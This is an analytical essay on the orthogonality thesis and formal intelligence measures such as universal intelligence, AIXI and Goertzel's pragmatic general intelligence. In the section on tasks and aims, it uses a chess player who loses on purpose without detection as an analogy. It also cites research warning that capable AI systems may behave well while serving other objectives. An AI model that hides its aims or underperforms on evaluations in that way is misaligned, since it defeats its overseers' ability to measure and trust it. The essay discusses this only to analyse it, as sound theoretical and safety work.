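# Test rewards and an agent's own final goals: what intelligence measures show about the orthogonality thesis

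## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and where do goals enter a measure of intelligence?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Writers on AI safety mostly use it to warn that a very capable machine won't necessarily be kind.

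A separate line of work tries to formally measure the intelligence of any agent, whether a person, a rat or a program. The best-known measure is probably universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, based on the idea that an agent's intelligence is its "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Roughly, an agent's score is the total reward it can expect to collect across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more.

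An agent that scores well on such a measure has succeeded at an enormous variety of goals, but those goals come from the test's rewards. The orthogonality thesis is about an agent's own final goals, so a high score may not be strong evidence about the thesis.

### Agents, rewards and goals

Legg and Hutter explain their set-up with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, a player guesses how many will show heads. A right guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The game then repeats with two new coins. The player is the agent, which in this literature means anything that picks actions in response to what it has observed. Whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. Each guess is an action, and the settled coins are an observation. The test also supplies a number called the reward, here a dollar or nothing, and the agent's score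 is the total of its rewards.

Formally, an agent is a rule, written π, that turns the history so far (every observation, reward and action up to now) into a probability for each possible next action. An environment is a rule, μ, that turns the history into probabilities for the next observation and reward. If the agent's task is to guess how many of two tossed coins land heads, a good π always guesses "one", because two fair coins show exactly one head half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. A cleverer π would keep count of the results and change its guess if the coins looked biased. Legg and Hutter leave open how an agent chooses its actions, so an agent could be an algorithm that prints the digits of √e or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

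Nothing in π records what the player wants. Suppose she has missed her lift and needs three dollars for the bus home. Getting home is her final goal, at least for the evening, and winning coins is an instrumental goal, pursued only as a means to it. We can write her final goal exactly as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for the outcomes she prefers. Here it gives 1 to any evening that ends with her on the bus home and 0 to any other.

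Say the game lasts five rounds. Always guessing "one" earns her $2.50 on average and gets her home half the time. Always guessing "two" earns her $1.25 on average and gets her home about one time in ten. She should guess "one" by either standard, so an onlooker could not tell from her play which standard she was using. After her third win, a fourth dollar would still raise her score but would not help her get home, so she may as well guess at random or walk to the bus stop.

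Total reward assigns a number to each history, so it is a utility function, but only one of many. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this with a new version of AIXI, Hutter's idealised and incomputable agent that maximises expected reward. The new version can maximise other utility functions over whole histories, and its environment need not issue rewards.

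### Bostrom's claim

Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph of intelligence against final goals, every point would stand for a possible agent. Some of those agents are very intelligent and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate decimals of pi forever, or fill the future with paperclips.

The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which philosophers often call instrumental rationality. This definition excludes moral wisdom and good sense about what is worth wanting. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for any that fall on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest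 ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan superbly, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays, and that is enough to make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, an agent could plan flawlessly without the faculty needed to grasp them. A critic could object, with some reason, that Bostrom wins by definition, because he sets aside the kind of intelligence most likely to count against the thesis. He does so because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system that plans well can change the world a great deal whether or not its goals are reasonable.

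One argument for the thesis starts from David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, learning more facts will not by itself give an agent a new final goal. Bostrom does not rely entirely on this view. He argues that even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them.

Decision theory makes a similar separation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. He points out that this is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, so the assumption concerns only how the agent pursues its ends.

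### Armstrong's narrower version

Bostrom attached a few caveats, such as that a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent in the first place. The same problem can arise if the agent wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Armstrong also describes an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the smarter being it might become. Any consistent reasoning system of a certain strength has a Gödel statement, which is true but which the system cannot prove, so becoming smarter would defeat the agent's goal.

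So he excludes goals that refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence, and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down or one that the agent needs twenty years to consult. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. The thesis needs an argument only for highly intelligent agents, since it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent.

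This still allows some very odd goals. Armstrong includes logically impossible ones, because an agent can work hard at a task it will never complete. Moral rules also qualify. An earlier draft of his paper, *General purpose intelligence*, translates a duty into a utility function that gives a history 1 if the agent always decides correctly and 0 otherwise. Neither exclusion rules out a utility function from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* on which the agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step. No policy is optimal for such a goal, even though acting at some point is better than never acting.

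The important words in the restricted thesis are "can exist". Armstrong distinguishes agents that could exist in theory from agents that people could build. For the theoretical case he relies on AIXI, which works with any reward signal. For agents people could build, he thinks his arguments make the thesis more likely but don't prove it. Bostrom adds in a footnote that even if most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, has the most explicit formulation. It uses the words "there exists at least one possible agent such that", and the agent can come from anywhere in the space of possible designs.

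The thesis claims that such agents are possible, but readers often take it as a claim about how common they are or how likely anyone is to make one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, separates the claim of possibility from the claim that unfriendly AI is a serious prospect, and from the much bolder claim that an agent's intelligence is no guide to its motives. In one informal poll on the forum, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose mere possibility. These samples are tiny and the wording plainly mattered, but the confusion seems real. The post's main criticism is that Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments show almost nothing about likelihood. That is correct, because the arguments address whether such agents can exist, which doesn't tell us how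 common they would be.

The thesis is also ambiguous about environments, which matters for any score that adds up results from many of them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, on which almost every pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in any given environment, from a weak one, on which almost every pairing is possible in some environment. Its counterexamples depend on the agent's environment, so they count only against the strong thesis.

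Current critics tend to accept that high intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal, but dispute whether it would be in practice. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but denies that such a narrow goal would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values altogether, arguing that intelligence evolved to serve survival and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Because this argument is based on evolution, it bears more on which minds are likely to arise than on which ones could exist.

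### The task and the aim

A strong chess player might have a sponsor who pays her for every game she wins, while her own goal is to lose after a good fight without anyone suspecting that she let it happen. If she ignores the money, she may have a near-perfect season by her own standard and still finish with no wins, the same count as a beginner who was trying hard to win. Yet losing convincingly to a weaker player takes skill, because she has to see the winning moves in order to avoid them and then find others that look natural.

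Now suppose she needs the sponsor's money to enter tournaments, so she wins this year in order to keep losing in later years. Her count is as high as that of someone who loves winning above all else, although winning is only an instrumental goal for her. In a similar case from Arbital, aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make paperclips for the aliens, and wouldn't have to care about paperclips to do it. In Armstrong's example, a gun to the head can redirect nearly all of a person's effort without changing how able that person is.

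A goal can therefore enter a measure of intelligence as the task that a tester scores, or as what the agent itself is trying to achieve. The orthogonality thesis is about the agent's own goal, whereas universal intelligence varies the task. The difference is easy to miss because the usual definitions sound alike. Armstrong's test of intelligence is whether an agent can "effectively achieve its goals in general situations", while Legg and Hutter's definition mentions goals without saying that they are the agent's own. Legg and Hutter make the two kinds of goal coincide by stipulating that the agent's goal is to maximise reward. But π is a rule for choosing actions, and the formula gives it a score whether or not the stipulation is true.

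Legg and Hutter saw part of the difficulty. They allow that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense but have no desire to use its intelligence on its surroundings, in which case the intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. The chess player is a harder case for them because she uses her intelligence in every game, but for a goal that nobody is scoring.

A similar gap appears in research on language models. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) found that most models they tested estimated the height of a toy block fairly well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger one. They conclude that task performance is better evidence of what a model can do than of how far it applies itself to the goal it has been set. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation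 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems grow more capable, since a system may behave well to serve other objectives, much as the player wins to fund her losses.

A high score on assigned goals might support the thesis. If one agent can do well at almost any task a tester sets, its competence seems to be general-purpose, and an agent that wanted to do one of those tasks for its own sake should be able to use the same competence.

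The measures might instead conflict with the thesis. AIXI, which maximises reward, has the highest universal intelligence, so an agent with other aims seems bound to lose points for having them. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the measure to environments that can punish as well as reward, where an agent that consistently collects punishments gets a negative score. The paper compares this agent to a person who answers every question wrong on a true-false IQ test, which is as hard as answering every question right. If the score simply is intelligence, that person is unintelligent, and a highly intelligent agent cannot want to fail the test.

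The remaining answer is that the measures are not evidence for or against the thesis. A high score would then show only capability at assigned tasks, just as the sponsor's tally shows how many games the chess player won but not what she wanted from them.

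## How do these measures use a reward in place of a goal?

Before an agent can achieve a goal in a test, it has to find out what the goal is. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but each agent would then have only one goal, and they wanted to give the same agent many different tasks. A tester could explain each task to a person in words, but can't assume that every agent understands language, since even a dog or a cat would understand little of an explanation.

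So they added a channel through which the environment sends the agent a single number, the reward, to indicate how good the agent's current situation is. They stipulate that the agent's goal is to get as much reward as it can. "So in a sense its goal is fixed", they write, but they don't find this very limiting, because anything could raise the reward. A dog that works for treats has a fixed goal in the narrow sense, but in a broader sense its goal changes whenever the trainer wants a new trick. If the organiser of the coin game started to pay for wrong guesses, a player who wanted the money would switch from "one" to "none" or "two" without wanting anything new.

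On this account, reward is the agent's final goal, and the tricks and guesses are instrumental goals. Even if every agent wanted reward, universal intelligence would cover a vast range of instrumental goals but only one final goal. An agent with its goal built in is much closer to what the orthogonality thesis is about. Legg and Hutter rejected that option because it would make their test less flexible, which is no reason to think that such agents are rare or unintelligent.

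Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, make the same assumption for a practical reason: they cannot see how to measure the intelligence of an agent without any goal-driven behaviour. This reason does not apply to the chess player who tries to lose, since her behaviour is also goal-driven.

### Turning a history into a score

The environment goes first, so a history repeats the sequence observation, reward, action. Each reward is a fraction between 0 and 1. The obvious way to score a history is to add up its rewards, but the total can depend heavily on when the tester stops counting.

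Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly learns to get a reward of 0.9 in every cycle with one that spends 80 cycles exploring, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has a total reward of about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at around cycle 640, and by cycle 1,000 it leads 936 to 900.

The standard remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per cycle. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 ten cycles away and about 0.004 a hundred cycles away, so an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Whatever factor the tester picks, some task will need more foresight than that factor encourages. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and each discount factor would have given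 a different one.

They decided to drop the discount and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, whatever the agent does. The coin game would qualify if the first prize were 50 cents, the next 25 cents, and so on. An agent's score in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect there, so V always lies between 0 and 1. If early success matters more than late success, the environment has to give more reward for it. The environment therefore determines even how patient the agent should be, regardless of the agent's own views about the future.

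### Which environments count, and for how much

Legg and Hutter include every environment that respects the cap and that a computer could simulate. An environment can be random, as long as a program can compute the probabilities, as it can for a fair coin toss. Legg and Hutter exclude incomputable environments because nobody could run a test in one on a computer, and because most of them would be infinitely complex, with little structure for an agent to learn.

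An environment here includes both how the world responds to the agent and the rule for issuing rewards. One chessboard therefore gives many environments, including one that rewards winning, one that rewards losing and one that rewards keeping both bishops. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe the full set as all computable environments with all computable reward functions. They use the measure to explain what they mean by superintelligence, though they say this use is "not literal".

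These environments cannot all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them and any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, justifying this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 would answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so they implicitly credit people for using the razor.

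A good guess can still turn out badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says "yes" and pockets it if the player says "no". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player will say "yes" every time, but the man will shoot anyone who says "yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer. They want weights that reward using Occam's razor on average, even if it sometimes leads to disaster.

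*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the measure. Goals raise a further difficulty. Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe, but an environment includes its reward rule, so the weights also determine which tasks matter most. Even if it is sensible to expect the world to be simple, that doesn't explain why success at a simply described task should count for more.

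Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long string of random digits has high complexity because usually no program can produce it in much less space than writing it out. The complexity of an environment is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2 to the power −K, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

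A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricate environment that always gives the maximum reward, even to an agent that does nothing. This environment has a small weight because its description is long.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language, which is called the reference machine. If we switch to another reference machine, we can always put a translator in front of the old programs, so no description grows by more than the length of the translator. The weights then change by at most a constant factor, but that factor could be huge, since a 100-bit translator allows a change of up to 2¹⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they accept that the choice can change which of two agents ranks higher, and they had no elegant way to choose a machine.

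Universal intelligence, written Υ, is the weighted sum of an agent's scores:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in the set. Each term is the agent π's expected total reward in μ, multiplied by the weight of μ.

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to a series of simple agents. One acts at random, and a slightly better one keeps a table of which actions have tended to bring reward after each observation, and usually takes the best one. This second agent does badly in an environment that gives reward only when the agent alternates between "up" and "down", because its table doesn't include its own last action. An agent with a longer memory can learn to alternate.

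The next environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward in every cycle. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down earns sixteen times what resting would have earned in that cycle. An agent that looks only one reward ahead will stay at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs. An agent that looks two rewards ahead will climb. In the long run, alternating between climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting forever.

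Each improvement generally raises Υ. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. This ordering is sensible and suggests that Υ measures something like flexibility. But every learner in the series picks its actions by their estimated reward, so the learners differ in ability but not in aim.

### Why AIXI comes first

AIXI takes this design to its limit. It treats every computable environment as one it might be in, and uses each one's weight, 2^(−K), as its prior probability. It updates these probabilities as observations and rewards come in. Before each action, it considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it, because no program can compute K in general. Schaul and colleagues mention a rough approximation that learned to play Tic-Tac-Toe and Pac-Man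 reasonably well.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in a "mixture environment", the weighted average of all the environments in the set. An agent's expected reward in the mixture equals the weighted sum of its expected rewards in the separate environments, which is Υ. So AIXI, which does best in the mixture, has the highest Υ by construction. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations.

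AIXI gets the top score because it has the best weighted total, but a much simpler agent can still beat it in a particular environment. For example, a test might have two environments. The first has a weight of 1/4 and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first move is "left". The second has a weight of 1/8 and gives a reward of 1 if the first move is "right". Neither environment gives any other reward. AIXI starts with "left" and scores 1/4. An agent that always starts with "right" scores only 1/8, but it beats AIXI in the second environment.

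The weights are also AIXI's starting beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a choice of weights that makes AIXI nearly certain that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI may then follow that policy and never learn to act well, but it would still get the highest score on a measure that used the same weights.

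Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method together. A trained model has already learned from its training data, so AIXI would need the same data before the two could be compared fairly.

### The goal system inside the environment

Legg and Hutter come closest to discussing an agent's own goals when they answer an objection to the cap on rewards. A game can easily have a maximum score, but requiring a cap seems odd when the environment is the whole universe. They agree that the universe does not itself define rewards for particular agents. Strictly speaking, they write, reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment". In humans this interpretation happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain.

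If the reward were part of the agent and fully under its control, the agent could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate framework would have a goal system, separate from the agent and the environment, that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For their purposes, they find it sufficient to treat the goal system as part of the environment.

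This simplification does no harm when scoring assigned tasks. If a computer can simulate the world and the goal system separately, it can simulate the two together, and the pair becomes one more environment in the sum. But this makes the goal system part of the test, while a separate one would at least lead readers to ask whose goal it was. A person who takes the test still has her own pains and wishes, but they affect her score only through her actions.

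### Goertzel's separate weights for goals

In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) proposes a measure called pragmatic general intelligence, which again separates the goal from the environment. He wanted it to better reflect the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are fairly general but specialised for certain environments and goals.

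Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, sets out the formula in full. A goal, g, is a function that turns a finite history into a reward. Each environment has a weight, ν(μ), and each goal has a weight within that environment, γ(g, μ), so a tester could give "find food" a large weight in a forest and a small one in a library. The agent receives its current goal as an extra input, next to its observations and rewards, and the current goal determines the reward. Goals can also have natural time-scales. A factor τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over an interval T of a given length, and 0 if it doesn't. The measure, written Π, is then

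Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

with the sum running over environments, goals and intervals. V is now the total reward that the agent can expect from pursuing g in μ during T. Goertzel doesn't fix the weights, and he notes that the score exists only where the sum converges.

Giving the agent the goal doesn't necessarily bring back the worry about language. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) associates goals with symbols from an alphabet. An agent may not know what a symbol means, but it still receives the rewards, so it could learn from them which behaviour goes with which symbol.

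Suppose the coin game is the only environment and each test lasts one round. The tester gives the player one of two goals: "guess right", with a weight of 0.8, or "guess wrong", with a weight of 0.2. Meeting the goal earns a reward of 1. In Legg and Hutter's measure these would be two environments, but here they are two goals in the same one. A player who reads the goal will guess "one" when the goal is to guess right and "two" when it is to guess wrong. She succeeds half the time at the first goal and three-quarters of the time at the second, so her score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. The table compares her with a player who always guesses "one" and a player who guesses at random, assuming that she uses ten units of computing to read the goal and work out the odds and that the other two use one unit each.

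| Player | Pragmatic general intelligence | The same, divided by computing used | Breadth (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the goal | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.85 |
| Always guesses "one" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Guesses at random | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The middle column shows Goertzel's efficient pragmatic general intelligence, which divides the reward for each goal by the computing resources the agent uses to achieve it. On this measure, the player who pays attention to her goal drops from first to last. Schaul and colleagues call this kind of weighting "seriously flawed" for a similar reason. A "hyperactive" agent that acts very fast and at random can get a high score from a low reward because each action uses so little computing. They prefer to give every agent the same limited time and measure the reward it achieves.

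Legg and Hutter think that efficiency should not be part of the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Efficiency clearly matters to anyone paying for the computing, but the rat example seems a good reason to report it as a separate number.

Breadth is meant to distinguish general agents from narrow ones. For each context (a combination of environment, goal and interval), Goertzel multiplies the agent's reward per unit of computing by the context's weight. He rescales the results to add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, which is high when they are spread evenly and zero when they all fall in one context. The random guesser is the broadest of the three agents because entropy depends on how evenly an agent's success is spread, not on how much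 it succeeds. This fits Goertzel's view that breadth is largely independent of capability, but it means that breadth is not very informative without a measure of ability.

Unlike Υ, the formula for Π has a symbol for the goal, but g always stands for a goal that the tester assigns. Its weight, γ(g, μ), depends on the goal and the environment, not on the agent. Suppose that one player reads the goals she is given carefully because she loves following instructions, and another because she needs the bus fare. If they make the same guesses, they have the same π, so they get the same score on every measure in the table. A tester could put all the weight on catching the bus, but that would set the same task for every player, including those who don't need the bus.

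Goertzel's measures assess how well an agent achieves the goals it receives, which he treats as only one aspect of intelligence. He thinks that no single number can capture intelligence, and that we should not understand real general intelligences as maximisers of a single utility function.

### Which goals the sums leave out

Legg and Hutter's set covers an enormous range of tasks, including winning at chess, losing at chess, and pressing a button only in prime-numbered cycles. It also includes many of the strange goals Bostrom imagines for a superintelligence, such as calculating the decimals of pi, as long as the environment rewards them. A goal qualifies if a tester can turn it into rewards that a computer can calculate, that never total more than 1, and that depend only on the agent's interaction with the environment. Some goals that an agent might really have do not meet these conditions.

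An agent might value every extra paperclip as much as the last, without limit. A capped total reward can't match this, so a tester would have to give smaller rewards for each extra clip, perhaps 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second and 1/8 for the third. More clips would still earn more reward, but an agent that wanted the reward would have to treat risk differently. An agent that valued all clips equally would give up one certain clip for an even chance of three or none. An agent that wanted the capped reward would refuse, because the certain clip is worth 0.5 and the gamble is worth about 0.44.

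Other goals are impossible to calculate. For example, a tester might want to reward an agent for correctly saying whether each program in a long series will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question in every case, so no computable environment could always mark the answers correctly.

Armstrong's example of a moral duty, with a utility of 1 if the agent always decides correctly and 0 otherwise, raises a different problem. Legg and Hutter's rewards are never negative, so an environment cannot take back a reward it has already given. Because a later wrong decision should make the agent's total 0, the environment can never give any reward, and even an agent that always decides correctly gets nothing. A tester could give 1/2 for the first correct decision, 1/4 for the second and so on, but an agent whose first wrong decision was its eleventh would already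 have collected about 0.999, when its total should be 0.

The more general version of AIXI in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* doesn't need rewards, but it still doesn't cover this duty because it requires a continuous utility function. Roughly, this means that a long enough beginning of a history must determine the utility of the whole history almost exactly. The duty doesn't meet this condition, because one mistake, however late, can lower the utility from 1 to 0.

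Goals about unobserved facts are probably the most important omission, because they are so ordinary. Suppose the coin player wants her winnings to go to charity, so she drops them into a charity box on her way out. She will never hear what became of them. One evening the money reaches the charity, and another evening someone steals it. Her history of observations, rewards and actions is the same both times, so her total reward is the same too, even though she achieved her goal only the first time. Goertzel's goals are also functions of the history, so his measure omits these goals too.

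*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the idea that a reward signal can express any goal. It calls goals "subjective" when their reward can be built from the agent's own observations. The player's goal is not subjective in this sense. A tester could watch the charity box and pay her when the money arrived, but the payment would then tell her whether it had arrived, and the task would no longer be about something she never learns. A tester who knew how often thieves struck could instead pay her the average value of her donation. That might encourage the same behaviour, but she would get the same reward whether or not the charity got the money.

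## What score does an agent get if it does not want the test reward?

In Legg and Hutter's tests, an agent can fail to collect rewards but can never lose any. Some of their environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, so every agent scores above zero. Legg and Hutter put an agent that acts at random at the bottom of their scale, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly".

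Alexander and Hutter studied lower scores by including environments that give punishments as well as rewards. Under certain conditions, an agent that seeks punishment as skilfully as another seeks reward gets the other agent's score with the sign reversed. An agent that ignores rewards gets zero, however capable it is.

### Mirror images

In Alexander and Hutter's version, rewards come from a fixed, finite set of fractions between −1 and 1, and a negative reward is a punishment. If the set includes 0.3, it must also include −0.3. Every agent's expected total reward in an environment must also settle on a value between −1 and 1, a requirement added because some totals never settle with negative rewards. For example, if the reward alternates forever between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0.

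Each agent has a dual, which acts as the agent would if every reward and punishment changed sign. Suppose an agent keeps opening a door because each opening has brought a reward of 0.5. Its dual would keep opening the door if each opening had brought a punishment of 0.5. Environments also have duals: if a chess environment gives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its dual has the same board and opponent but gives −1 for a win and 1 for a loss.

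Changing the sign of every reward is a much bigger change than subtracting 1 from each. An agent that knew exactly how an environment assigned rewards would usually act the same after the subtraction. Alexander and Hutter note an exception for agents that can quit, since a player should stay at a slot machine that always pays between $0 and $1 but leave if the range drops to between −$1 and $0.

The proof compares two games. In one, an agent π plays in an environment μ. In the other, the dual agent π′ plays in the dual environment μ′. Every history in the first game has a mirror image in the second, with the same observations and actions but opposite rewards. A history and its mirror image are equally likely, because at each step the duals use the probabilities that the originals would use for the mirror-image history. So every possible total in one game matches an equally likely opposite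 total in the other:

V(π′, μ′) = −V(π, μ)

The dual of a dual is the original, so we can move the mark from one environment to the other:

V(π′, μ) = −V(π, μ′)

A dual agent in an ordinary environment gets the opposite of what the original agent would get in the dual environment. To turn this into a result about universal intelligence, Alexander and Hutter need one more condition, which is that μ and μ′ always have the same complexity and therefore the same weight. They call a reference machine that meets this condition symmetric. With a symmetric machine,

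Υ(π′) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π′, μ) = −Σ 2^(−K(μ′)) × V(π, μ′) = −Υ(π)

The middle step uses the previous equation and the equal weights. The last step holds because a list of every environment's dual is a list of every environment in a different order.

An ordinary programming language is unlikely to be symmetric, but Alexander and Hutter show how to make it symmetric. Every program in the new language starts with an extra bit, either POS or NEG. After POS, the program runs as before. After NEG, the machine reverses the sign of the rewards in the history before the program reads it, then reverses the sign of the reward that comes out. Changing that bit turns a program for an environment into an equally long program for its dual. The proof also requires histories to be encoded in bits so that no history's code is the ending of another's, because otherwise it could be unclear where the program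 stops and the history starts.

The extra bit removes a bias. Researchers count high numbers as good only by convention, and in a "pessimistic parallel universe" they might have chosen the opposite. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had already used such a bit in a practical test. The first bit of each randomly generated environment determined whether the rewards were reversed, and they ran each environment with both values of that bit. As they intended, an agent that acted at random scored zero.

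An agent that ignores rewards scores zero. Its actions don't depend on the rewards in its history, so reversing them changes nothing and the agent is its own dual. Since a dual's score is the negative of the original agent's, the score must be zero. For example, a chess grandmaster who always plays to win, whatever the reward, scores zero because for every environment that rewards her for winning, an equally weighted one punishes her just as much. A player who resigns every game on the first move gets the same score.

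In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) point out that agents also score zero if they notice rewards but would act the same if the rewards' signs were flipped, such as an agent that responds only to the size of a reward. They also prove the converse: if a measure gives zero to every agent that is its own dual, it must be symmetric. Their argument uses an agent that in effect tosses a coin before each test and then acts throughout as either π or its dual π′. This agent is its own dual, so it scores zero. Its score is also the average of the scores of π and π′, so one of those scores must be the negative of the other.

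The 2023 paper calls it "reasonable to expect" that a measure of intelligence would give zero to agents that ignore rewards. That is reasonable if the score measures success at assigned tasks. As a judgement of intelligence, it seems wrong to me in easy cases like the grandmaster's, because she gets zero for being indifferent to the pay and would get the same score if she played badly.

### Ten presses of a lever

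In a small example, an agent makes ten presses, each on a red lever or a blue one. In world A, each red press gives a reward of 0.1 and each blue press gives −0.1. In world B, the rewards are reversed. The two worlds are each other's duals, and for now each has a weight of 1/2.

A reward seeker doesn't know which world it is in, so it tries blue first. In world B, blue gives a reward, so it keeps pressing blue and finishes with 1. In world A, it loses 0.1, switches to red for the other nine presses and finishes with 0.8. Its average is 0.9.

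The seeker's dual also tries blue first. In world A it gets the punishment it wants, stays with blue and finishes with −1. In world B the first press gives it a reward it does not want, so it switches to red and finishes with −0.8. Its average score is −0.9, as the theorem implies.

An agent whose final goal is to press the red lever presses it ten times in each world. It fully achieves its goal in both worlds, but its total reward is 1 in world A and −1 in world B, so its score is 0.

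Zero is the middle of the scale here, but the same pattern appears without punishments. If the good lever gave a reward of 0.1 and the bad one gave nothing, the seeker would average 0.95, the red-lover 0.5 and the dual 0.05. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, observe that it is also as hard to score very low as very high on the original scale. The agent with the lowest possible score, which they call AIXI's "twin sister", minimises expected reward just as AIXI maximises it.

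An agent whose final goal is something other than reward can still get a nonzero score. Suppose the red-lover believes that the tester will give a roomful of red levers to any agent with a high score. It then has an instrumental reason to earn rewards, so it acts like the seeker and scores 0.9. If it believed that the levers went to agents with low scores, it would act like the dual and score −0.9, even though its final goal would be the same.

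An agent can also use rewards purely as information. Its final goal might be to leave a record of which world it was in, using red for A and blue for B. It presses blue once, learns from the reward which world it is in, and spends the other nine presses on the record. It scores 0.9 without wanting a high score, even as a means to something else. With the opposite code, it would score −0.9. The zero-score result therefore concerns how an agent responds to rewards, which depends on its beliefs as well as its final goal.

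### Ignoring the sign

Alexander and Hutter knew that a negative score might be unfair to an agent that meant to get it. They suggest that we could take the absolute value of the score, which drops the minus sign. If we assume that an agent with a negative score desires punishment, we can call it intelligent. They say this would fit better with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

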